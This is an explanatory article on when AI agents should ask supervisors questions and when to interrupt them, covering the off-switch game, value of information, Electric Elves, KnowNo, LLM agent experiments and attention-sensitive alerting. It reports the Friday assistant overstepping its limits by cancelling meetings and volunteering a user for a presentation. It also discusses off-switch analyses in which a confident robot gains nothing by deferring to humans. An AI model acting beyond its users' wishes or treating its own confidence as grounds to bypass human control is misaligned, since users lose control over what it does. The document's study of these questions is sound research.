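A more certain robot has a reason to act without asking, but no reason to disable its off switch. The off-switch game treats the two as one move because both bypass the human. In practice, an agent can work while a stop button stays available, and the button takes none of the supervisor's attention until the supervisor looks at what the agent is doing.

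If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever the stakes, the gain in the example falls from 5 to 5 − 14*e*. A human who is wrong 10% of the time still adds 3.6, but above an error rate of about 36% the robot would do better alone. If asking also subtracts 2 from the gain, that limit falls to about 21%.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, in which the human allows the action with probability

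1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

A larger β means a less reliable human. When β is 10, the human in the example allows the harmful action only 0.7% of the time but also stops the good one 27% of the time. The gain falls from 5 to about 2.5, and almost all of this drop comes from good actions the human stopped.

For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain is

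σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of utility U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The positive term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow U. The negative term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it just as often but at random.

A robot that is certain of U therefore gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human, and loses by deferring to a fallible one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that if a person is not fully rational, a robot that learns their preferences from what they communicate will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

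Making the robot as uncertain as possible would be a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty defers so readily that it becomes inefficient. Such deference wastes the supervisor's attention. In the original paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The same calibration requirement also rules out overconfidence, which makes an agent ask too little.

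### A cost that rises with each question

So far *c* has been the same for every question, but a tenth question in an hour is surely more annoying than the first. *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users* (Jung, 2010) describes a line of work that accounts for this. In Fleming and Cohen's basic model, the system asks a question when its benefit exceeds its cost, which includes bother. The benefit is the expected utility of the decision with the answer minus the expected utility without it. In a later version by Michael Cheng, the cost of bothering someone rises with "bother so far", at a rate that depends on how willing that person is to help.

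Suppose a question to the clerk costs £4, plus a £2 surcharge for each earlier question, and the surcharge halves every hour. An agent has just asked three questions when it receives an invoice with a 1% chance of being wrong. Paying a correct invoice is worth £20 and paying a wrong one loses £500, so paying this one unchecked has an expected utility of 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 500 = £14.80. The clerk's check would raise this to £20, so the question is worth £5.20. That is more than the usual £4, but asking now would cost £10. The cost would fall to £7 after one hour, £5.50 after two and £4.75 after three, so if a late payment does little harm, the agent could hold the invoice for three hours and then ask.

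If each question raises the cost of later ones, an agent also has to consider the questions it expects to ask later. Suppose it has asked nothing so far but expects to ask two important questions in the next few minutes. Asking about the 1% invoice first would add £2 to the cost of each, so its full cost is £8, and the agent should pay the invoice without asking. An agent that compares each question only with the current *c* will tend to use up the clerk's patience on minor matters. The same happens if several agents question one clerk and each counts only its own questions.

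Cohen, Jung and colleagues (2011), in *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother*, applied the approach to choosing which medical expert to consult in a hospital emergency room. Their results come from simulations, which can show that the method makes good decisions if the bother curves are right, but not how quickly real doctors lose patience.

### When the supervisor doesn't reply

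An agent that asks a question and waits for the answer may lose more from the delay than it gains from the answer. Researchers at the University of Southern California learned this around 2000 with Electric Elves, a system of office assistants that they used themselves. Each member had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. Friday contacted its user through a desktop computer or handheld device.

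Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe the failures of Friday, a software assistant. The first version learned from its user's past choices which decisions to make and which to hand over. After handing one over, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other people at a meeting waited in the room, not knowing whether the user would come. The researchers then had Friday make the decision itself if the user didn't answer within five minutes. One user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had drawn too broad a rule from its examples. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

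The researchers replaced the fixed time limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which plan in advance who will have the decision and for how long. In the strategy H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent does. If the agent takes over at time T, the expected utility of asking first is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no reply by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)].

P(t) describes how likely the human is to reply at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the loss from waiting. A strategy can also include an action that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting.

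Suppose a meeting starts in five minutes and Friday doesn't know whether its user will attend. The user's own decision is worth 10 and Friday's guess is worth 6. Each minute of waiting after the meeting is due to start subtracts 2, and postponing it by 15 minutes subtracts 1. These values are invented, but Scerri and colleagues did use average reply times of five minutes for users at a desk and an hour for users on a handheld.

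| Strategy | User at a desk | User on a handheld |
|---|---|---|
| Friday decides at once | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Ask and wait as long as it takes | 6.3 | −100.4 |
| Ask, then decide after 5 minutes | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Ask, postpone after 5 minutes, decide after 15 more | 9.6 | 6.2 |

Postponing helps when the user is at the desk, because the extra time will probably bring a reply, but on the handheld the user usually still won't answer. The table also leaves out the burden of the interruption. If that burden is more than about 0.3, Friday shouldn't ask at all when the user is away from the desk.

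Scerri and colleagues prove that no single strategy is best in every situation, and show that the agent should take a decision back once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's judgment. If each extra minute does the same harm and a reply is equally likely in every minute, waiting never becomes less attractive, so an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely. In the example, taking the decision back makes sense because the harm from waiting jumps when the meeting is due to start.

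A later version of Friday chose its strategy by planning ahead for possible replies and for getting no reply. The group used it for more than six months, and the authors report that it made thousands of these choices sensibly. Some users still wanted guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or require Friday to consult them.

Transfer-of-control strategies can also involve several people. In an example Jung takes from Cheng's work, a presenter, Ed, has to cancel a talk. The strategy Bob(5)Ed(10)Agent gives the team leader, Bob, five units of time to choose a new slot, then gives Ed ten, then lets the agent choose. Cheng also distinguishes asking someone for a fact from handing them the whole decision. Jung adds a step that recalculates the strategy at intervals, because the best doctor to ask in an emergency room may have become busy after the agent made its plan.

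### Asking to guarantee a success rate

Value of information depends on utilities and probabilities, and either may be hard to get. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, needs neither utilities nor calibrated probabilities. It turns a model's scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, for example 90% of the time. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. The robot acts if the set contains only one option and asks for help if it contains more.

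To build the sets, a designer collects past instructions for which the right action is clear, and records the model's score for each right action. For a 90% guarantee from 99 past instructions, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest of these scores. If this is 0.2, the set for a new instruction contains every option that scores at least 0.2. Suppose the instruction is "put the bowl in the microwave". If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.40, both are in the set, so the robot asks which to use. If they score 0.90 and 0.10, it uses the plastic bowl without asking.

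The guarantee holds even for a poorly calibrated model, provided the new instructions resemble the past ones. If the model's scores separate right from wrong options badly, KnowNo produces larger sets of options and so asks the supervisor more questions. A threshold calculated from overconfident probabilities would lead to wrong actions instead.

Unlike asking by value, conformal prediction ignores the stakes. If someone asks for a cup and two identical cups are on the table, each may score 0.5, so the robot asks, even though the answer is worth nothing. If a payments agent gives "pay" a score of 0.9 and no other option reaches the cut-off, it pays without asking, although the earlier calculation required a 99.2% chance of being right. The designer can demand a higher success rate for payments than for cups, but choosing those rates requires the same judgments about stakes that the method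 seemed to avoid. The guarantee is also an average, so a robot that succeeds 90% of the time overall may fail much more often on one rare kind of instruction.

KnowNo is also designed to ask for as little help as possible. Conformal prediction helps by keeping the average set of options small, but this isn't quite the same as asking the fewest questions, because a set of two options and a set of five each lead to one question.

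### Which question to ask

Agents can often find an answer without the supervisor, so the value of a question depends on what else the agent could do. In the model by Wang and colleagues, a missing fact is in the company's records with probability *p*, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*p*α(1 − α)^*k* / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*].

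With *p* at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the chance of finding the fact on the next attempt falls from 30% to 21%, 14% and then 8%. Each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't there at all, which strengthens the case for asking. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask earlier than an idle one, because it can do that work while the person answers.

The most informative question may not be the most valuable one. Suppose the payments agent gives two budget codes for an invoice equal probability, and a wrong code costs £2 to fix. It also gives the new bank details a 90% chance of being right. A perfect answer about the code carries one bit of information, and one about the bank details carries only 0.47. But the answer about the code saves £1 on average, while the clerk's check of the bank details is worth £20. An agent that always asked the most informative question would waste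 the clerk's time on the budget code.

Dong and colleagues have the agent estimate the value of each candidate question, subtract the cost of asking it, *c*, and ask the question with the highest result. The agent updates its beliefs after each answer and repeats the process until no question is worth its cost. Because it looks only one question ahead, it can undervalue questions that are useful together.

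Suppose a supplier has four bank accounts, one in pounds and one in euros at each of two banks, and all four are equally likely to be the right one. As before, a correct payment is worth £20 and a wrong one costs £500. If the agent learns only the currency, it still has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong bank, so it leaves the invoice unpaid, just as it would have done without asking. The same is true if it learns only the bank, so neither question is worth anything by itself. Asking both is worth £20 and costs £8, but an agent that looks only one question ahead will ask neither.

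Looking further ahead solves this but takes much more computation. With five candidate questions and three possible answers to each, an agent has to evaluate 15 cases to look one question ahead, 225 to look two ahead and 3,375 to look three ahead. Asking for both facts at once, for example by listing the four accounts, also solves it and needs less computation. If that takes the clerk six minutes instead of four, the net gain is £14, compared with £12 for two separate questions. However, a message that combines many requests becomes hard to answer. On the scale that Zhang and colleagues use for reading effort, messages that bundle several requests get a worse rating.

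### Experiments with language-model agents

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured what an answer is worth by supplying it themselves. They took 84 tasks with a piece of information missing and ran them more than 6,000 times on four models. Depending on the run, the agent got the information at the start, partway through, or never. They measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

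On tasks that used various software tools, agents that didn't know what they were supposed to produce succeeded 40% of the time. If they learned it a tenth of the way through, this rose to 78%, close to the 80% for agents that knew from the start. Learning which data to use raised success from 33% to 46%. Learning missing rules or limits made no difference on these tasks, where success stayed at 12%, but raised it from 56% to 81% on a set of programming tasks. Some of these averages come from only a handful of tasks. Still, an agent that treats every gap in its instructions as equally important will ask many useless questions.

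The value of an answer also falls as work goes on. According to Gulati and colleagues, if a fraction C of the agent's actions already depends on the missing fact, the answer can be worth at most 1 − C of its original value. Explaining the goal halfway through the tool-use tasks raised success only from 40% to 44%.

They also let three models from late 2025 decide whether to ask questions, in 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, by which time an answer about the goal has lost most of its value.

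Dong and colleagues tested whether calculating the value of information leads to better choices. They prompted a model to estimate the probability of each possibility, imagine the replies to each candidate question, and re-estimate the probabilities for each imagined reply. The agents had to guess one of 100 animals, diagnose one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, choose flights, and shop from vague requests. The researchers compared this method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model judge when to stop, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The value-of-information method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task and cost of asking.

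The method did best when the stakes differed between tasks. Correctly diagnosing a disease earned ten times the reward of correctly guessing an animal, so the method kept asking about diseases after a confidence threshold would have stopped. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on these two guessing tasks show how the method performed as the penalty for each question increased.

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
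|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the best policy was to ask nothing, and the method scored below zero because it kept asking. With accurate probabilities this shouldn't happen on average, since the agent would ask only when the expected gain exceeded the penalty. The model probably overestimated how much it would learn. Choosing the highest of several rough estimates makes this worse, because the highest is often the biggest overestimate. Dong and colleagues also gave the agents a list of possible questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents can generate good ones themselves.

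The method did less well in the customer-service tests by Zhang and colleagues. They adapted it into a filter that let a question through only if the amount of information it was expected to reveal about the user's needs exceeded a threshold. The table gives averages for eight models on scales from 0 to 100. A language model judged how worthwhile each question was.

| Method | Task reward | Attention cost | Judged value of questions |
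|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 | 65.7 |
| Value-of-information filter | 47.4 | 30.7 | 58.6 |
| Limit of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 | 69.4 |
| Same limit, with a review of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 | 71.7 |

The filter lowered the reward without saving any attention, whereas the plain limit more than halved the attention used. The filter measured how much the agent would learn rather than how much the result would improve, which may explain part of its failure.

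A limit doesn't determine which questions the agent should drop, so Zhang and colleagues added a review before each one. The agent keeps a record of everything the user has said and a summary of what it has found. A second call to the same model then approves the question, replaces it with a clearer one, or blocks it because the answer is already in the record or the agent can find it with its tools. This cut the attention cost by a further 13% and the reward by less than one point. When the researchers removed the record and summary, the review lowered both the reward and the judged value of the questions at the same attention cost, presumably because the reviewer couldn't see what the user had already said.

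How much a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking. GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as any of the other six models.

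## When to interrupt

A worthwhile question can come at a bad moment. Asking a clerk about a supplier's bank details while they are closing the month's books disrupts them more than asking ten minutes later would. But a late answer also has drawbacks. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) gives a method for weighing the disruption against the delay. The paper is mainly about email, but the method also applies to an agent's questions.

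### The cost of an alert now

A computer can't observe how hard someone is concentrating, so the method estimates the probability of each of several states of attention, such as focused writing, browsing, a meeting or travel. It does this with a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of related facts depend on each other. The network's inputs are the person's calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, sounds in the room, the program in use, and mouse and keyboard activity. A fuller version also uses the person's earlier states.

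The expected cost of alerting (ECA) is

ECA = Σ C(A, F_j) × p(F_j | E),

where F_j is a state of attention, E is the evidence about it, and C(A, F_j) is the cost of alert A to a person in that state. The cost depends on the design of the alert too. A window that covers the person's work until they close it costs more than a note that fades by itself.

In an invented example, an interruption reduces the clerk's utility by 40 units during deep focus and by 5 otherwise. If the probability of deep focus is 0.7, the expected loss from an alert is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 5 = 29.5 units.

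### The cost of a late reading

In general, delay is costly because it leaves the person with worse options. If H_j is a possible state of the world and u(A, H_j, t) is the utility of taking action A at time t in that state, the expected cost of delayed action (ECDA) is

ECDA = max_A Σ u(A, H_j, t₀) p(H_j | E) − max_A Σ u(A, H_j, t) p(H_j | E).

The expected loss from reading a message at a later time t is the expected utility of the best action at t₀, when the message arrives, minus that of the best action at t. In competitive bidding, for example, a late reader may have lost the chance to bid.

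Listing actions and utilities for every email would be impractical, so Horvitz and colleagues sort messages into classes and give each class a constant rate of loss. A message's expected criticality (EC) is its average rate of loss,

EC = Σ C^d(H_i) × p(H_i | E^d),

where H_i is now a class of message, C^d(H_i) is the loss per minute for that class, and E^d is the evidence in the message. The expected cost of delayed review (ECDR) is this rate multiplied by the delay:

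ECDR = (t − t₀) × EC.

Suppose a message loses 6 units a minute with probability 0.2 and 0.1 units a minute with probability 0.8. Its expected criticality is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.28 units a minute.

People also check their messages without an alert, so the system needs to know how soon that will happen. If I_j is a possible interval between two checks and t_last is the time of the last one, the expected loss without an alert is

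ECDR′ = EC × Σ p(I_j) × (t_last + I_j − t₀).

If the clerk checks every 30 minutes and last did so 10 minutes before the message arrived, the message will wait 20 minutes and lose 25.6 units. The expected value of transmitting an alert (EVTA) at time t is the part of this loss that the alert would prevent, and the net value (NEVA) subtracts the interruption:

EVTA = ECDR′ − ECDR

NEVA = EVTA − ECA.

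An immediate alert would prevent the whole loss, but its net value is 25.6 − 29.5 = −3.9, so the system waits. After ten minutes, an alert would save only 12.8, but if the probability that the clerk is in deep focus has fallen to 0.1 by then, its net value is 12.8 − 8.5 = 4.3, and the system should send it.

The decision in this example is close. The system would alert the clerk immediately if the probability of deep focus were below 59%, if the clerk wouldn't otherwise see the message for at least 23 minutes, or if the probability that the message was urgent were 24% instead of 20%. Calibration therefore matters as much for timing a question as for deciding whether to ask it.

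### Grouped alerts

One alert can carry several messages. For *n* messages, the net value is

NEVA = Σ EVTA(M_i, t) − ECA(n),

where M_i is a message and ECA(n) is the cost of an alert about all of them. Suppose a second message like the first arrives at almost the same time, and that an alert about both costs 33 units because it takes longer to read. The two messages together save 51.2, so the net value is 18.2 and the system alerts the clerk.

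This sum assumes that the messages are independent. Horvitz and colleagues note that messages that arrive close together may be about the same matter, in which case adding their values overstates the benefit. If the second message only repeats the first, the alert still saves 25.6 and the system should have waited.

The formula compares an alert now with no alert at all, so a positive net value doesn't mean that now is the best time. If the clerk will finish the books in three minutes, waiting until then loses 7.7 units, but an alert about both messages may then subtract only 8.5. The net value would be about 35 instead of 18.2.

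### PRIORITIES

Horvitz and colleagues built the method into a family of email programs called PRIORITIES. The programs estimated the probability that a message was urgent with a linear support vector machine, the same kind of classifier that LookOut used. The classifier used the sender, the number of recipients, and whether the user had replied to that sender before. It also checked for future dates, direct requests, and phrases such as "as soon as possible".

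The researchers trained one classifier on about 1,500 messages. One of the researchers then rated the urgency of 200 emails that had arrived over three days, and the ratings correlated at 0.9 with the calculated criticality. This is encouraging, but the ratings came from only one person, who had helped build the system.

Many people at Microsoft received an early version of PRIORITIES, which could sort mail by criticality, play a different sound for urgent messages, and forward them to a phone or pager when the user was away. A more advanced version calculated the net value of an alert using a hand-built model of the user's attention. The 1999 paper gives no results on whether the alerts came at better times, so evidence for the timing calculation has to come from elsewhere.

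### LookOut's delay

LookOut had a simpler timing problem because the user's activity was already known. They had just opened an email, and an offer to open the calendar before they had read it would be distracting. Horvitz had LookOut record how long several users spent on a message before they started the scheduling service by hand. This time rose slowly with message length at first, then faster, then levelled off. The delays were a matter of seconds.

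LookOut used a standard curve based on these studies, but it could also fit one to an individual user by regression. Users could instead set a fixed delay. The model learned only from messages for which the user wanted the calendar, and the recorded time included the time taken to decide and click, so LookOut may have acted slightly late, which is probably better than acting early.

### Breaks in the task

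An interruption should do less harm when someone has just finished part of a task, because they have less to keep in mind than in the middle of it. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (Mehrotra and Musolesi, 2017) traces this idea to Miyata and Norman (1986) and reviews experiments that support it. People found interruptions less disruptive at the start of a task or after its end than at other points.

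*A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments*, by Anderson, Hübener and colleagues (2018), recommends interrupting at task boundaries or during routine work. It also recommends giving people a moment beforehand to memorise where they are in their task, and a hint afterwards about what they were doing.

In a 2007 study that Mehrotra and Musolesi describe, observers marked these breaks in recordings of people at work. Statistical models then learned to predict the breaks from events such as closing an application or switching to another document. Depending on the type of break, 69–87% of the predictions were correct.

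*Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) tested such models on new task sequences. The models detected breaks reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling large breaks from small ones. In a second study, people were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications came at breaks than when they came immediately.

*People's Interruptibility in-the-wild* (Tsubouchi and Okoshi, 2017) describes the largest test, a 21-day study that Yahoo! JAPAN ran in September 2016 with 687,840 users of its Android app. The app used phone data, such as movement and ringtone volume, to predict when the user had reached a break, and held each notification until then. One common sign of a break was a still phone starting to tilt. The average delay was about four minutes, but users' response time after delivery fell by 49.7%. In most cases people opened the notification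 no later overall than they would have without the delay, and sometimes they opened it earlier.

The researchers counted a predicted break as correct if the user opened the notification within ten seconds, so the model learned to predict when people open notifications quickly. Someone who opens one quickly may still lose track of what they were doing, so these results don't show that the interruptions did less harm.

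*Not So Timely* (2025) used data from a large Chinese notification platform and found that messages sent just as people turned on their screens reduced their use of the app that day. This may be because people often turn on a phone to do something in particular. A sign that a supervisor is active, such as opening a laptop, is therefore weak evidence that they are free.

### Bounded deferral

A system that always waits for a break could hold an urgent question for hours. Under bounded deferral, it waits for a free moment only up to a limit, then delivers the alert even if the person is still busy. ("Deferral" here means delaying an alert, not handing a decision to a person.)

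*Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) studied how long such waits would be. It first used five hours of office recordings in which two people had marked how costly an interruption would have been at each moment. A program manager's high-cost periods lasted 21 seconds on average, and a software developer's lasted 202 seconds.

They then collected 4,803 busy periods from 113 Microsoft employees over three working days. Each person had set rules for when they counted as busy, based on the program in use and whether there was a conversation nearby. The busy periods lasted 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds, and most ended within two minutes.

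The researchers expected messages to wait less than these figures suggest, because a message can arrive partway through a busy period. But more messages arrive during long busy periods than during short ones. For a message that arrives at a random busy moment, the average wait is

(43² + 52²) / (2 × 43) ≈ 53 seconds.

That is still short enough for most email. A greater concern is that under rules like these, a person may count as free when they glance at another window during a difficult task.

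A case study used one week of two people's email to test different limits on how long an alert could be delayed. With a limit of four minutes, the number of alerts that reached them while they were busy would have fallen from 20 to 4 for the first person and from 80 to 0 for the second. For the second person, a limit of just over a minute would have been enough for the most urgent messages. These figures come from logs, so they can't show how the two people would have felt about the delays.

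The best limit depends on how quickly the message loses value and how soon the person is likely to be free. Achloptas and Horvitz derive it in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*. Let f(t) be the loss from a delay of t minutes, B the cost of interrupting a busy person, and g(t) the probability that they are still busy after t minutes. The expected cost of a limit of t is

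W(t) = [B + f(t)] × g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × [−g′(s)] ds.

The first part covers the case where the person is still busy at the limit, so the system interrupts them. The integral covers the case where they become free at an earlier time *s*, and the only loss comes from the delay.

If a busy person becomes free at a constant rate *r*, then g(t) = e^(−rt), and the slope of the cost is

W′(t) = e^(−rt) × [f′(t) − rB].

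Waiting longer therefore reduces the expected cost as long as f′(t), the loss from another minute of delay, is less than rB, the interruption cost that minute is expected to save.

Suppose the clerk is in deep focus, which will last another ten minutes on average, so *r* is 0.1 per minute. The loss from interrupting now is 35 units greater than at a free moment (40 instead of 5), so rB is 3.5 units a minute. A message that loses 1.28 units for each minute of delay should wait until the clerk is free, however long that takes. One that certainly loses 6 units a minute should go through immediately.

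With a steady loss and a constant *r*, a limit on the wait is never better than both alerting the clerk immediately and waiting until the clerk is free. A limit can help when the loss speeds up. Suppose a message loses 0.5 units a minute for eight minutes, then 10 units a minute for five minutes as a deadline approaches, and nothing after that. The expected cost is 35 for an immediate alert, 20.4 for waiting until the clerk is free, and 18.5 for waiting at most eight minutes. If the rapid loss lasted only three minutes, waiting without a limit would be best, with an expected cost of 14.4.

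Real busy periods probably don't end at a constant rate. If they did, their standard deviation would equal their average length, but in the study of 113 employees it was larger. This suggests that someone who has been busy for a while is less likely to become free in the next minute than someone who has just started. If so, waiting becomes less attractive over time, which is a reason to limit the wait even when the loss is steady.

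### Agents that wait for an answer

The loss from delaying an agent's question also depends on what the agent does in the meantime. Suppose each minute of delay loses 1.28 units while the agent has other work and 4.28 when it is idle. An idle agent should interrupt the clerk immediately, because 4.28 is more than 3.5. An agent with six minutes of other work should wait up to six minutes for the clerk to become free, then interrupt. The expected loss is then 25.0, compared with 35 for interrupting immediately and 29.3 for waiting until the clerk is free, however long that takes.

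An agent should prepare its question well before it runs out of work. Wang and colleagues prove that having other work can change the agent's best first move. In one of their examples, a missing fact has a 50% chance of being in the company's records, and one search is enough to find out. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. With one unit of other work, it should ask immediately, since the person can answer while it works.

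Asking early lowers the total cost, but the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, so it takes more of their attention. Asking early is worthwhile partly because the agent can withdraw the question if it finds the fact first, though in the same example allowing withdrawal cuts the total cost only from 3.60 to 3.55.

In this model, submitting a question interrupts the person immediately. If the agent could queue its question silently, it could ask early and leave the timing of the alert to a rule such as bounded deferral.

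Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents carry out simulated purchases, four at a time, with a scripted manager. Under one policy, the agents asked the manager without searching. Under another, they did all the other work first, then searched once, and asked only if the search failed.

| Manager's availability | Cost of a search | Ask without searching | Work, search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|
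| Always | 0.1 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The figures are average total costs over ten sets of purchases. Putting off the question added a lot to the total cost when the manager could have answered at once, but made little difference when the manager was rarely there.

When an agent continues on a guess instead of stopping, the loss comes from work that depends on the guess. In the tool-use tests by Gulati and colleagues, learning the goal 10% of the way through nearly doubled the success rate, but learning it at 30% added only 10 percentage points. Because the answer loses value fastest at the start, even a short time limit before alerting the supervisor would give up most of that value. An agent unsure of its goal should ask immediately, probably just after the supervisor hands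 over the task and is still thinking about it.

Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer, but could do harm if it came very late. Agents that got it 90% of the way through succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% for agents that never got it. On programming tasks, however, even late answers helped. Agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it.

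Late answers also waste work. In simulated office tasks, actions an agent took before getting an answer were counted as wasted if a fully informed agent hadn't needed them. The wasted share rose from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through to 22% when it came 90% of the way through. Some of those actions were useful exploration, so the true waste was probably smaller.

### Prompts, digests and check-ins

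A digest delivers everything at fixed times. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) tested digests on 237 smartphone users in India. For two weeks, each participant got notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day, or not at all. Those who got them three times a day felt more attentive, less stressed and more in control of their phones than those who got them as usual. Those who got none had few of these benefits and were more anxious about missing something.

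The results are self-reported, and the analysis left out the 31% of participants who completed too few surveys. The three deliveries were at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm, but participants could open any app to check for urgent messages. A supervisor would need a similar way to check an agent's digest early, because an agent that stopped at 9:05 am would otherwise lose almost six hours.

The table compares the options using the earlier numbers. Suppose agents produce eight questions at random times over two hours. The clerk is in deep focus 70% of the time, and a spell of focus lasts another ten minutes on average after a question arrives. Check-ins and digests come when the clerk is free, and each extra question in a group adds 3.5 to the cost of an alert. The table leaves out the time needed to answer, which is the same for every option.

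| When the clerk sees the question | Average wait | Total cost at 0.1 units a minute | At 1.28 | At 4.28 (agent idle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | none | 236 | 236 | **236** |
| At the next free moment | 7 minutes | **46** | **112** | 280 |
| At a check-in every 30 minutes | 15 minutes | **46** | 188 | 548 |
| In one digest after two hours | 60 minutes | 78 | 644 | 2,084 |

For minor questions, regular check-ins work as well as waiting until the supervisor is free, and they don't require a program to detect when that is. When an agent can't continue without an answer, it is best to ask immediately. Based on the figures, sorting questions by urgency seems better than sending them all the same way.

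Check-ins work better if agents prepare for them. Wang and colleagues point out that people often answer several questions in one session, and suggest that agents should have their questions ready when it starts. The paper's model allows only one answer per period, so it doesn't measure the benefit of preparing questions in advance.

Another option is to display questions quietly and let the supervisor choose when to look. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents about what they did while an agent ran. Most runs were too short for other serious work, and their length was hard to predict. Ten people often watched the agent, which felt like a waste of time, and eleven switched to other work, which could absorb them for longer than they intended. They wanted help using the wait, but without pop-ups, and one expected to react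 to prominent suggestions with "don't tell me what to do".

The researchers then built Sidecar, a side chat next to the agent's main window. It lists decisions the agent has made without asking and suggests ideas to explore, but never requires a response. Sixteen people tried tasks with and without it. With Sidecar, they spent less time away from the task and noticed details they had left out of their instructions. Although Sidecar didn't interrupt them, they also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how its suggestions related to what the agent was doing.

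A quiet display is also easy to miss. One interviewee said they often failed to notice that an agent had finished, even when they were watching for it. If an agent can't continue until the supervisor answers a question, the supervisor still needs an alert once the limit has passed.

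## Measuring mental effort and setting its price

The payments example has so far used an invented price of £1 a minute for the clerk's attention. To replace it with an estimate, a company has to measure how much effort a question takes and then decide what that effort is worth compared with a correct payment. Neither step has a standard method, and two measures of the same interruption can give opposite results.

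### Time spent and time lost

Time is the easiest thing to measure, but working faster can hide the effect of an interruption. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, asked 48 people, most of them German students, to play a personnel manager answering three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, an experimenter playing their boss phoned or messaged them with a question every two minutes. The questions were about personnel in one set and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. The times below exclude the minutes spent on the questions, and the ratings run from 1 to 20.

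| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

When interrupted, people finished the emails more than two minutes sooner and made about as many errors, but they reported more stress, frustration and effort. Measuring time alone would therefore make the interruptions look helpful. Mark and colleagues suggest that people hurried to make up for the time they expected to lose. Each set took only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people could keep this up all day.

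Another measure is how long people take to get back to their work, but the result depends heavily on definitions. In the office logs that Iqbal and Horvitz collected, a switch to email counted as a response to an alert if it came within 15 seconds, and a task counted as resumed once the person had spent more than 15 seconds on it. In 27% of cases, people stayed away from the window they had been using just before the interruption for more than two hours. The average recovery time of sixteen and a half minutes must exclude these cases, which alone would raise the average above half an hour.

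The logs also don't show that the alerts caused all of the delay. People who ignored an alert and later chose to switch to email took almost 16 minutes to recover, nearly as long. Leaving the task may matter more than what prompted people to leave. In interviews, people seemed largely unaware of how long their diversions lasted, so a survey would probably have produced much lower figures.

Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) describes a Cardiff University experiment in which even a five-second on-screen interruption slowed the next step of a seven-step computer task. Logs with a 15-second cut-off can easily miss such a delay.

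### Ratings, sensors and logs

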